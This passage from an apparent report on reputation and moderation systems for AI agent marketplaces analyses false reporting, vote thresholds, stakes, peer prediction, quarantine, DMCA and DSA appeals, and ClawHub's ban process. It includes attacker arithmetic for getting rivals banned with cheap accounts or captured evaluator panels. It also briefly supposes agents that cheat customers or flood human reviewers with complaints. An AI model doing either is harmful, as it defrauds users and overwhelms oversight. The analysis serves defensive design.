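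The 2008 paper also calculates how many votes a removal should require. If a removal takes n votes, the attacker has roughly n turns to do damage, while M colluding attackers can remove up to M/n honest cars. The sum n + M/n is smallest when n = √M, so with 16 attackers the best threshold is four votes, if that many honest cars are available to cast them. In the paper's simulation of 303 cars in Manhattan, the best threshold was usually a single vote.

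That rule would be alarming in an agent marketplace, but it follows from counting one turn of delay as no worse than removing one honest car. If removing an honest participant were ten times as bad, the best threshold against 16 attackers would rise to √160, or about 13. A marketplace could also set different thresholds for different accusations, requiring fewer reports for password theft than for overcharging. Raya and colleagues simulated attackers who colluded to remove honest cars, but they left for future work the case of attackers who choose strategically between voting and sacrifice.

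### Rationing accusations

A platform can also limit how many accusations each participant may make. *CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh et al., 2025) describes such a system for self-driving cars that share sensor data. Each car compares the data it receives with its own observations and sends a central authority an upvote or a downvote. Each vote must include a recent signed message from the car being rated, which shows that the two cars were near each other.

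CATS lets a car vote on the same target only once in a given period. It also lets a car downvote only one other car during a second, separately set period, which grows longer if the car keeps downvoting the same target. A car whose score falls below a threshold becomes untrusted, so others keep checking its data but stop using it for driving decisions. A ban requires downvotes in two separate time windows, which were 20 seconds long in the experiments. An isolated downvote leads only to a warning that later expires.

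Bans are temporary. After a waiting period, the owner can declare the car fit and rebuild its score through upvotes. An owner who doesn't want to wait can take the car to an approved inspection station, which restores it at once and clears its record of bans.

An attacker therefore needs two cars to get one honest car banned, and neither can downvote again until long after the victim has returned. Suppose a ban lasts one day and a car can cast one downvote every ten days. Two cars could keep a rival off the network for one day in ten, and keeping it off continuously would take 20.

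But CATS also makes each successive ban longer, which could help a persistent attacker. If every ban were twice as long as the last, the fifth would last 16 days, longer than the attackers' ten-day wait. CATS also lengthens their wait if they keep downvoting the same car, but they could bring in other attackers. Inspection is therefore an important protection for honest owners. An agent marketplace could offer an independent audit for the same purpose.

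In simulations of rush-hour traffic in Berlin and Boston, with more than 27,000 cars at a time, CATS took less than 58 seconds on average to ban a misbehaving car. Compared with the next-best system, it let through about 230 times fewer bad messages but blocked about 4.2 times as many good ones. The deliberate attackers in this experiment sent false data but voted honestly, so the false downvotes came from cars with faulty sensors. Those cars seem to have caused CATS to block more good messages. In another test on the Boston data, in which 5% of cars misbehaved, CATS blocked 0.49% of good messages when one fifth of the misbehaving cars were faulty and 1.03% when four fifths were.

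*IPEK* (2026) takes a related approach, in which a car loses its credentials only after its trust score has stayed below a threshold for three consecutive rounds. Rounds are 50 seconds apart, so revocation takes at least 100 seconds. A brief burst of false ratings can't get a car's credentials revoked, but the delay also lets a dangerous car keep its credentials for longer.

None of these limits would hold on a marketplace where identities are nearly free. CATS relies on the manufacturer to vouch for each car's identity and on tamper-proof hardware to protect its key, so an attacker needs another car to get another vote. On an agent registry, the attacker in the example would need 20 accounts instead of 20 cars, and those might cost $20.

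A marketplace could apply the limits to verified owners instead of accounts. It could also require a deposit for each vote, but an attacker would lose little if the marketplace always returned the money. Twenty deposits of $100 would tie up $2,000, which costs $100 a year in lost interest at 5%. That is cheap for keeping a competitor permanently out of business, so the marketplace would have to keep the deposit when it found a report false. Limits on votes also restrict honest reporters, since a customer cheated by two agents on the same day could report only one.

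### Fining every complaint

*Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2011) proposes penalising both sides when a platform can't tell which one is lying. The method is for customers who keep returning to the same provider. If the provider admits that a job went wrong, it refunds the customer and neither suffers a penalty. If it says the job went well and the customer disagrees, the customer pays a small fine and the provider receives a negative report.

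The provider can respond to false complaints, which limits how many a malicious customer can make. In the paper's example, a pizza sells for 1 unit and costs the provider 0.8 to deliver properly. Deliveries arrive on time 99% of the time, so the provider earns 0.99 − 0.8 = 0.19 on an average order. If a negative report costs it 2.5 units, it can tolerate false complaints on up to 0.19/2.5, or 7.6%, of a customer's orders. Above that rate, it does better to stop making an effort for that customer and refund every order, which avoids further negative reports. The customer then gains nothing by staying.

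A malicious customer can get away with a false-complaint rate of 7.6% only if the provider believes that honest customers sometimes complain by mistake. If honest customers never do, the first false complaint exposes the attacker, who can't make another without returning under a new name. Jurca and Faltings acknowledge that their limit depends on identities being hard to change. A competitor with 50 cheap accounts could file 50 false complaints and pay a small fine for each.

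The fine also discourages honest complaints. Customers and providers can settle into a pattern where the provider occasionally delivers a cold pizza and the customer reports a good one, because finding another supplier would cost more. In the example, up to 10% of the recorded reports could be falsely positive. Customers who always report bad service despite the fine can help. If a provider believes 40% of customers do this, it will give bad service at most once to a customer who keeps complaining.

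Jurca and Faltings also explain that if every negative report against a provider does the same damage, ten people who coordinate do no more harm than ten who act separately. Coordination helps when the penalty rises faster than the number of reports. ClawHub's published rule was an extreme case, since three reports had no effect and a fourth hid the listing.

### Paying people who agree

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, needs no verifier because it pays each rater according to how well their rating predicts another rater's. Suppose half of a marketplace's agents are good and satisfy 90% of customers, while the other half are bad and satisfy 30%. A satisfied customer has reason to think the agent is good, and should put the chance that the next customer will be satisfied at 75%. A dissatisfied customer should put it at 37.5%.

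The platform treats each rating as the matching forecast, f. It then looks at another customer's rating, x, which is 1 for satisfied and 0 for dissatisfied, and pays 1 − (x − f)<sup>2</sup> dollars. This is one of several payment rules that reward an honest forecast. If the other customer is honest, the average payments are:

| Customer's real experience | Payment for rating "satisfied" | Payment for rating "dissatisfied" |
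|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 81 cents | 67 cents |
| Dissatisfied | 63 cents | 77 cents |

Telling the truth pays more than lying in both cases, but collusion pays even more. If all customers agree to report dissatisfaction whatever happens, the platform pays each of them 86 cents, even when their complaints about the agent are false, compared with an average of 79 cents for honest customers. If they all agree to report satisfaction, each receives 94 cents. Jurca and Faltings say their method is less vulnerable to collusion than methods that pay reporters according to their peers' feedback.

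A competitor can also gain more from lying than it loses in payments from the platform. In this example, a satisfied customer loses only 14 cents by lying. To deter someone who would gain $20 from a false rating, the platform would have to make every payment about 142 times larger.

Peer prediction also assumes that an agent treats all its customers alike. If it serves 18 customers well and robs two, a victim's experience does little to predict anyone else's, and an accurate complaint may earn the victim less than false praise. The method is therefore better suited to measuring ordinary quality than to finding agents that choose their victims.

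### Plans for agent registries

*ERC-8259*, a draft standard for Ethereum, would create a shared registry of threats from AI agents. Each agent would have a reputation between 0 and 1,000, and reporters would add threat signals from 0 (benign) to 4 (confirmed malicious). Under the draft's suggested rules, other software would automatically reject any agent with a reputation below 300 or a threat level of 3 or more.

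The draft lists false threat reports as a danger and gives three possible defences, all still "under discussion": requiring several parties to sign important updates (a quorum), making dishonest participants lose a stake, and limiting how far values can change in a given period. The published function for submitting a threat takes an agent's identifier, a threat level, a change in reputation and a link to further details, but doesn't require a stake.

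A limit on score changes would protect an agent only if it also covered threat levels. Suppose reputation could fall by at most 50 points a day. An agent with a perfect score would take 15 days to fall below 300, which gives its owner time to respond. But software following the suggested rules would reject the agent at once, whatever its reputation, after a single signal at level 3, which means an attempted exploit. Requiring a quorum of signers would help if they were independent, but not if one attacker controlled enough of them.

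Discrediting an agent that trades large sums could be worth far more to a rival than any stake a small user could afford, and someone would still have to decide which reports were false. The draft prefers to combine stakes with endorsements and scores based on behaviour, but it doesn't specify how large a stake should be or who would judge the reports.

In the discussion below the draft, the operator of a scoring service called Agent Health Monitor suggests publishing a confidence level with each score. The service has scored about 20,000 agents' wallets and treats a lack of evidence differently from evidence of bad behaviour. A confidence level would help an agent with one unconfirmed accusation, because other software could ask for more information before rejecting the agent.

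ERC-8259 has a working threat registry that has recorded more than 380 signals on a test network. Tokens on test networks have no real value, so even a stake there wouldn't show how people behave when they have money to lose. ERC-8004, which agents already use on live blockchains, requires no stake from raters.

A related standard, ERC-8183, covers jobs that agents do for one another and relies on named evaluators to accept or reject the work. Agent Health Monitor's operator says that the standard has been through a second phase of deployment, and that Agent Health Monitor and another service, ThoughtProof, took turns as evaluator in a pair of jobs. The operator says these evaluators rely on published methods that others can rerun, not on stakes. Evaluators also have reputations to protect, which gives them some reason to be careful.

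A marketplace could also require evaluators to stake money. It might choose five for each dispute, with a chance of selection proportional to their stakes, and take money from those who vote against the majority. An attacker would gain nothing by splitting its stake among fake identities, but it could increase its chance of selection by buying a larger stake. An attacker with 10% of the total stake would control a majority of the panel in about 0.9% of disputes. With 30%, it would do so in about 16%, and over ten separate disputes against the same rival, it would have an 83% chance of controlling at least one panel.

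Penalising the minority also gives evaluators a reason to guess what the others will say, a weakness it shares with peer prediction. An evaluator who notices a deception that the other four have missed would lose money for pointing it out. If most evaluators are language models that make the same mistakes, the stakes would reward those mistakes. A marketplace could instead penalise evaluators only when a later audit overturns their verdict, but it would then need an auditor that both sides trust.

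## Notice, appeal and limits on automatic restriction

Stakes make false reports more expensive to file. A platform can also make them less rewarding by restricting the accused agent less severely until someone has checked the report. A competitor who would file a false report to get a rival suspended for a weekend might not bother if the report only put a warning on the rival's page.

### What each restriction costs

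Removal and a temporary hold both take an agent off the market, but a hold keeps its ratings, address and credentials so that the platform can bring it back. Down-ranking leaves the agent available to customers who already know it but keeps many new ones from finding it. A warning label leaves the choice to customers, so a guilty agent can keep cheating those who ignore the label or whose software never reads it. Limits on risky actions let the agent keep working but block actions such as deleting files or making large payments.

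Suppose a wrongful absence costs an innocent agent's owner $300 a day, and a guilty agent left alone costs its victims $1,200 a day. If p is the chance that the reported agent is guilty, putting it on hold before the review is better than doing nothing when

p × 1,200 > (1 − p) × 300

which means whenever p is above 20%. The length of the review doesn't matter here, because both costs grow at a steady daily rate. If the agent's offence were sending too many messages, at a cost of $50 a day, p would have to be above 86%.

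The table adds the other restrictions and assumes a five-day review. The costs of the milder restrictions are guesses. With removal, an innocent owner also pays $3,000 to rebuild what the platform deleted.

| Restriction during the review | Cost if innocent | Cost if guilty | Average cost if p = 10% | If p = 50% | If p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $6,000 | $600 | $3,000 | $5,400 |
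| Warning label | $300 | $4,500 | $720 | $2,400 | $4,080 |
| Lower rank | $750 | $3,000 | $975 | $1,875 | $2,775 |
| Limits on risky actions | $200 | $600 | $240 | $400 | $560 |
| Temporary hold | $1,500 | $0 | $1,350 | $750 | $150 |
| Immediate removal | $4,500 | $0 | $4,050 | $2,250 | $450 |

Immediate removal is never the best choice, since a hold stops a guilty agent just as completely and does less damage to an innocent one. Limits on risky actions do the least harm overall when p is between about 4% and 68%, and a hold does the least harm above that. Limits work only if the platform can separate the dangerous actions from the rest. It can block an agent's payments while letting it answer questions, but if an agent that only writes advertisements is accused of writing misleading ones, limiting the dangerous action would stop all of its work.

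The choice between a hold and limits on risky actions also determines how much an attacker gains from a false report. If a competitor captures a third of whatever an innocent owner loses, it gains $500 from a false report that leads to a five-day hold, even if the verifier eventually rejects the report. With limits on risky actions instead, it would gain about $67.

A platform that holds agents automatically may therefore lower p by attracting more false reports. Suppose it receives 40 true reports and 10 false ones a month, so that p is 80% and a hold is the right response. If competitors notice the automatic holds and file another 90 false reports a month, p falls to 40/140, or 29%, and the platform should switch to limits. It can detect this fall only by checking reports and counting the false ones.

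The assumption that costs stay the same each day is also a simplification. An agent that steals passwords may do most of its damage in the first hour, which favours acting at once. An innocent agent's customers may wait a day for it to come back but find a replacement within a week, which favours short holds. A hold that ended after 24 hours unless a person renewed it would cost the innocent owner $300 instead of $1,500. The obvious way to abuse this rule would be to flood the reviewers with other reports, so that a guilty agent's hold ran out before anyone looked at the case.

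### Quarantine instead of removal

In August 2024, PyPI, the index from which Python programmers install shared code, switched from deleting reported projects to quarantining them. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that administrators' main response to a report of malicious code had been to delete the whole project, which was very difficult to reverse. A quarantined project stays in the database, but nobody can install it and its owner can't change it. An administrator can then restore or delete it.

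By the end of December, PyPI administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and released one. That project had broken a rule against deliberately unreadable code, and its owner fixed it after PyPI contacted them. The single release suggests that few of the holds were mistakes, but it is weak evidence about automatic holds, because a person decided on each hold.

PyPI then had one full-time security employee, and malicious projects could stay up through nights and weekends. It therefore considered quarantining projects automatically, based on reports from observers, who are security researchers PyPI has approved, and from anyone else with an account. Reports from two observers, or from one observer and one other user, would trigger a quarantine. PyPI would count only one ordinary user's report, no matter how many ordinary users reported the project.

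PyPI's proposed rule would have been much harder to abuse than ClawHub's four-report rule, because throwaway accounts could never trigger a quarantine by themselves. They could still turn one observer's mistake into a quarantine. PyPI presented it as one idea among several and was still working out what "enough" credible reports would mean.

The quarantine also applies to a whole project, even if only its latest release is malicious. If someone broke into a respected developer's account and uploaded one bad release, everyone would lose access to the earlier, safe ones. PyPI accepted this because it expected such cases to be rare. An agent platform might instead hold only the bad version, so that customers could go back to the last good one.

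Other companies restrict access in narrower ways. When GitHub restricts code that has both legitimate and harmful uses, it usually puts the code behind a login instead of removing it, and makes the restriction temporary where it can. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeal* describes cases in which the company pauses an organisation for unusual activity but a member's own account remains in good standing. Members can request a review from the screen where they see the pause notice.

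### Notice and counter-notice in US copyright law

American copyright law has the best-known procedure for removing material first and hearing the other side later. Section 512, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, protects a company from paying damages for what its users store on its service if it acts "expeditiously" on a valid notice. The notice must identify the copyrighted work and the material to remove, and include a signature and contact details. The sender must also state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, but declares under penalty of perjury only that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner.

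The company must promptly tell the user about the removal, and the user can reply with a counter-notice. A counter-notice requires more of the user than the original notice required of the accuser. The user must swear, under penalty of perjury, to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, give a name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The company forwards the counter-notice to the accuser, then restores the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving it, unless the accuser has gone to court by then.

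Ten business days is two weeks, so at $300 a day an innocent agent's owner would lose at least $4,200, even after sending a perfect counter-notice within an hour. Anyone who only wanted a rival gone for two weeks could file a false notice and then not contest the counter-notice.

The duty to restore also applies only to material that a company stores for its users, so a search engine that removes a link after a notice doesn't have to put it back. If agent registries worked under the same rules, a marketplace that hosted an agent's listing would have to restore it after a counter-notice, while a directory that pointed to the agent could leave the agent out permanently.

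Section 512(f) is supposed to deter abuse. Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay the damages, including legal costs, that result when a company relies on the claim. The same applies to lying in a counter-notice. Loren (2011) argued that the provision could change how copyright owners behave if people took it seriously, but that it had seldom done much. Loren also found that most companies' practices made counter-notices difficult to use.

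That assessment is 15 years old, but the wording of the law explains much of the difficulty. The victim has to prove that the accuser knew the claim was false, so a careless accuser who believed it isn't liable. The victim also has to find the accuser and show a loss large enough to justify a lawsuit. The company that removed the material in good faith is largely protected from liability. The penalty for a false report, P, is therefore close to zero for a competitor abroad with a throwaway account.

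### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act covers much more than copyright and deals more fully with the process inside the company. Article 16 of the text published by the Council of the EU (2022) requires services that store users' content to let anyone report illegal material. The sender of a notice should explain why the material is illegal, give its exact location, state that they believe the claim, and in most cases provide their name and email address.

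If the service restricts a user's content or account for breaking the law or the service's own rules, Article 17 requires it to explain why by the day the restriction begins. Demotion counts as a restriction, so an owner whose agent fell from third place to twelfth because of a report would have a right to be told. The service must say whether a notice led to the decision and whether it used automation. It names the person who sent the notice only where strictly necessary, which gives reporters some protection from retaliation.

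Article 20 lets users complain about such decisions free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the response, so a company can't leave it entirely to a model. If a complaint shows the decision was wrong, the company must reverse it "without undue delay". Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, infers that companies should disable disputed material at first and delete it only after the time for complaints has run out. But Article 20 sets no deadline in days, and doesn't lift the restriction while the complaint is open.

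Users can also take the dispute to a certified independent body under Article 21. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The company doesn't have to follow the decision, but it pays the fees if it loses. Husovec describes the system as one of second opinions that companies can't easily ignore. A decision after three months is not much use to an agent that loses most of its customers within a week.

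People whose reports are rejected can complain too. This helps honest victims whom the company wrongly turned away, but it also gives a false reporter another attempt. If two independent reviewers each wrongly accept 2% of false reports, and the second looks at every report the first rejects, a false reporter's chance of success rises from 2% to about 4%.

Two further articles treat reporters according to their records. Under Article 22, a national regulator can give an organisation the status of trusted flagger, and platforms must then deal with its notices first. Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Article 22 Digital Services Act*, notes that platforms used to make such arrangements voluntarily. An applicant must show expertise, accuracy, objectivity and independence from online platforms, and a trusted flagger must publish a yearly report on its notices. Article 22 doesn't explicitly require a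 flagger to be independent of the competitors of those it reports, which would be an important condition on a marketplace for agents.

Platforms review notices from trusted flaggers first, but those notices can still be wrong. If a platform gives the regulator evidence that a flagger has sent many inaccurate notices, and the regulator opens an investigation, the flagger loses its trusted status until the investigation ends. This is itself a temporary hold, and someone could use a malicious accusation to impose it on a good flagger, but they would first have to persuade the regulator to investigate.

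Article 23 requires platforms to warn people who frequently send "manifestly unfounded" notices, then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. The platform has to consider how many bad notices they sent, what share of their total these made up, how serious the abuse was and, if possible, what they intended. Considering the share as well as the number protects an active reporter who is wrong 20 times in 1,000. But unless the platform connects the accounts, an attacker can avoid this by sending one false notice from each of 50 accounts, because no single account sends them frequently.

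A cap on reports might not be a lawful substitute. According to Husovec, some companies used to limit how many notices they accepted from one account or internet address, and Article 16 now prohibits such limits unless the company can justify them. A limit like ClawHub's 20 active reports per user could therefore be hard to justify if it stopped someone from reporting illegal material.

### What transparency reports can show

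The act requires larger platforms to publish how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed and how many senders of unfounded notices they suspended. If a marketplace restricted 1,000 agents, received 200 complaints and reversed 50 decisions, at least 5% of its restrictions were mistakes by its own judgment. The true share could be much higher, because some innocent owners won't have complained.

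Reports that platforms publish voluntarily often leave out the outcomes of complaints. SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report* covers Trustpilot, a site where customers review businesses. In 2024, businesses flagged 601,000 reviews for breaking the site's rules and consumers flagged 92,000, so businesses filed 87% of the flags. Businesses have the most reason to watch their own pages. They may be defending themselves against fake reviews or trying to remove honest criticism, and the totals don't show how often they do each. An agent marketplace should publish how many reports it received from each kind of reporter and how many of those it upheld.

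### Which of these rules would cover agents?

Section 512 would cover a complaint that an agent's listing contained somebody else's code, but not one that the agent stole data or cheated a customer. Its counter-notice procedure and its penalty for misrepresentation therefore wouldn't apply to most reports against agents.

The Digital Services Act reaches further. A marketplace that stores listings and shows them to the public in Europe looks like an online platform under the act, so an owner whose listing it hid could use Article 17 to get a statement of reasons and Article 20 to file an internal complaint. The act applies less clearly when a platform suspends an agent for its actions, such as entering another company's server, because Article 17 covers restrictions based on information that the user provided. Husovec argues that content moderation under the act extends to users' behaviour,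 which would help the owner.

Several gaps remain. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 to 23, although they still have to give reasons under Article 17. Husovec points out that the internal complaint process doesn't cover labels and warnings. For an agent, a label may be as damaging as a suspension, because other agents can be programmed to refuse anything that carries one. If those agents decide for themselves whom to refuse, after reading a bad score on a public blockchain, there may be no company to complain to.

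Article 16 allows "any individual or entity" to submit notices, and a software agent is probably neither, so a report filed by an agent would presumably count in law as its owner's. A suspension for unfounded notices should then apply to the owner and all of the owner's agents, which would make it a much better deterrent than suspending only the agent that filed them. Section 512(f) is harder to apply, because if an agent sends a false notice that its owner never read, it isn't obvious that any person "knowingly" misrepresented anything.

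Agents could also file so many complaints that human reviewers can't keep up, and human review would then stop protecting innocent owners. If each complaint takes a person ten minutes to review, 5,000 complaints take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work, and a language model could write them all in an afternoon. Article 23 lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who abuse the system, but somebody has to establish the abuse case by case.

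### Holds, bans and appeals on ClawHub

ClawHub now has more kinds of restriction than it did when four reports could hide a skill. According to OpenClaw, a severe finding or a policy problem can put a listing or a publisher on hold. A hold may hide existing listings or keep anything new from the publisher hidden until a review. Owners may still see diagnostics that explain the problem. Staff can lift the hold once they confirm a false positive.

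ClawHub's automatic process can warn a publisher and later act against the account, but it doesn't count signals in which ClawHub has less confidence. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* adds that a signal "does not prove abuse by itself" and only helps staff decide what to review. This is a little hard to reconcile with the automatic process, since a strong enough signal can apparently lead to a penalty without a staff decision. The warning gives an innocent publisher some time to object, but ClawHub doesn't guarantee a warning in cases of obvious abuse.

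A banned publisher can lose its account, its listings and its API tokens, which are the keys that let software act through the account. Someone who can't sign in can appeal through an online form. This is an improvement, because under OpenClaw's earlier documentation they had to contact the maintainers through a support channel. However, OpenClaw doesn't promise a decision by a set date, or say whether the person who imposed a ban can also decide the appeal.

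Copyright complaints go through a separate form. According to OpenClaw's *Content Rights Requests*, the sender doesn't need an account, and staff review each request by hand before they hide the listing, restore it or leave it unchanged. An attacker can therefore file a complaint without leaving an account behind, but must persuade a reviewer to get anything hidden. This is still safer than ClawHub's original report button, because accounts are easy to create and reviewers are harder to fool repeatedly.

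A publisher called iret77 complained on GitHub that ClawHub had marked a skill as suspicious because of installation scripts in earlier versions, although the current version contained only documents. If so, the label was out of date. It may still have been a useful warning, because the new documents told users to download a script and run it directly, which ClawHub's rules now forbid when users can't easily review the script first.

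### Who may switch off a person's agents?

ClawHub can remove a publisher from one marketplace, but a national identity system could cut off all of a person's agents from every service that checks their credentials. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) helped to build such a system in China, which was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, and describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*.

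The system links each agent to a verified person without telling businesses who that person is. The Ministry of Public Security knows the person's identity but not which agents they run. The State Information Center, another government body, knows which agents belong to the same person but not who that person is. An agent proves that it is linked to a verified person each time it calls a service that requires this proof. If the Center revokes the credentials, those services reject the agent at its next call.

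He and colleagues call this a "pseudonymous kill switch" over a person's agents. Because of the system's privacy, a business that bans one agent can't tell when the same owner returns with another, but the centre can block everything linked to that owner without learning a name. This makes whitewashing much harder, but it also makes a wrongful restriction far more expensive. For an owner with 40 agents that each earn $300 a day, a hold on one costs $300 a day, and a hold on all of them costs $12,000 a day.

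Competitors can't trigger the switch with reports alone, because the centre's procedures allow it to act only on a formal request from an authorised government agency. The centre does have the technical ability to act alone. An attacker would therefore have to persuade an official or misuse an official's position, which is much harder than opening four accounts. But this protection depends on the officials' judgement, and He and colleagues acknowledge that nothing technical would stop an improper request.

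They also note that by July 2026 nobody had settled which agencies could ask for a revocation, or whether it would cancel existing credentials or only prevent new ones. There was no defined appeal, and no commitment to publish how often agencies used the power. He and colleagues recommend that tracing an agent to its owner come with independent oversight, regular review of the rules and published statistics, and they think revocation needs equally careful governance.

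An appeal would be awkward to design, because an owner who wanted to object might have to reveal which agents they run, which the system is built to hide. The agency that made the request would also need to hear the appeal or be accountable to someone who could. Similarly, under European law, when a platform restricts something because of a certain kind of official order, the user can't use the platform's internal complaints system and has to challenge the order itself.

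Using the system was voluntary when He and colleagues wrote about it, and services could choose whether to require its credentials. An owner whose credentials were revoked could still deal with services that didn't require them. The harm from a wrongful revocation will therefore depend on how many services come to require the credentials.

### After a successful appeal

Winning an appeal may not restore everything an agent lost. According to Tessl's *clawhub-moderation*, a copy of the instructions for ClawHub's staff tool, a ban hides the publisher's skills, removes their comments and revokes their API tokens. Lifting the ban restores the skills it hid, but the tokens stay revoked. This is a sensible precaution, because someone may have stolen a token while the account was in dispute, but any software that used the old tokens will keep failing until the publisher replaces them.

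Restrictions can also overlap. When staff lift a hold on a publisher, ClawHub restores only the skills hidden by that hold, according to OpenClaw. A skill that was also hidden for another reason stays hidden. If an attacker gets a listing restricted in two ways, its owner therefore has to get both restrictions lifted. It would help if staff who granted an appeal also checked every other restriction based on the same accusation.

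Restoration also takes time. In *fix*, vyctorbrzezowski (2026) explains that ClawHub restores an unbanned user's skills in several background steps, and proposes that each step first check whether the user has been banned again and stop if so. This would prevent old restoration work from undoing a justified new ban, but a second wrongful ban could leave an innocent publisher with only some of their skills restored.

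Lost rank is harder to repair. Suppose a marketplace ranks agents by how many jobs they completed in the past 30 days. An agent that does 30 jobs a day has a count of 900, and its closest rival has 700. After a wrongful ten-day hold, the agent's count is 600 and the rival is ahead. If the lower rank brings the agent only 20 jobs a day, its count falls to 400 over the next 20 days, as the busier days before the hold drop out of the 30-day window, and then recovers to 600. It never overtakes the rival again, even though the platform has fully reversed the hold. The platform could prevent this by counting the agent's last 30 days of normal trading outside the hold, which would put its count at 900 on the day it came back.

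A restriction can also persist in copied blocklists after the marketplace corrects its own list. PyPI now publishes each project's status, such as active or quarantined, in a form that installers and copies of the index can read automatically. They can pick up a correction the next time they check the status, but PyPI can't control when they do. Chinese services that check an agent's credentials at every call wouldn't have this problem, since they don't need an old copy.

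Where services do keep copies, each entry could expire after a week unless the source renewed it. A wrongly listed agent would then be blocked for at most a week after the correction. But if the source went offline, guilty agents would also regain access to all these services as their entries expired, so permanent entries might still make sense for confirmed thefts.

The way an owner gets a restriction lifted can also harm them later. GitHub distinguishes an appeal, in which the user disputes the violation, from reinstatement, in which the user agrees to fix it and follow the rules in future. If reinstatement were quicker, an innocent owner losing $300 a day might accept it and end up with a violation on record. A later reviewer could treat the next false report as a repeat offence.

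When a platform makes the same mistake about many people, it shouldn't wait for each of them to appeal. Google announced an automatic unban for all affected accounts in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on its developer forum about bans linked to third-party tools such as OpenClaw. A marketplace that discovers a false reporter could likewise reopen every case in which that reporter's claims decided the outcome.

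None of these procedures reliably compensates an innocent owner for lost income. Section 512(f) allows a claim against someone who knowingly filed a false report, but the owner has to identify that person first. Article 21 covers the cost of the dispute but not the lost sales. A marketplace could refund its fees for the days of a wrongful hold, or pay the owner a fixed sum per day from the stakes that false reporters lose. A payment of $300 a day would also give the marketplace a reason to finish its reviews sooner.
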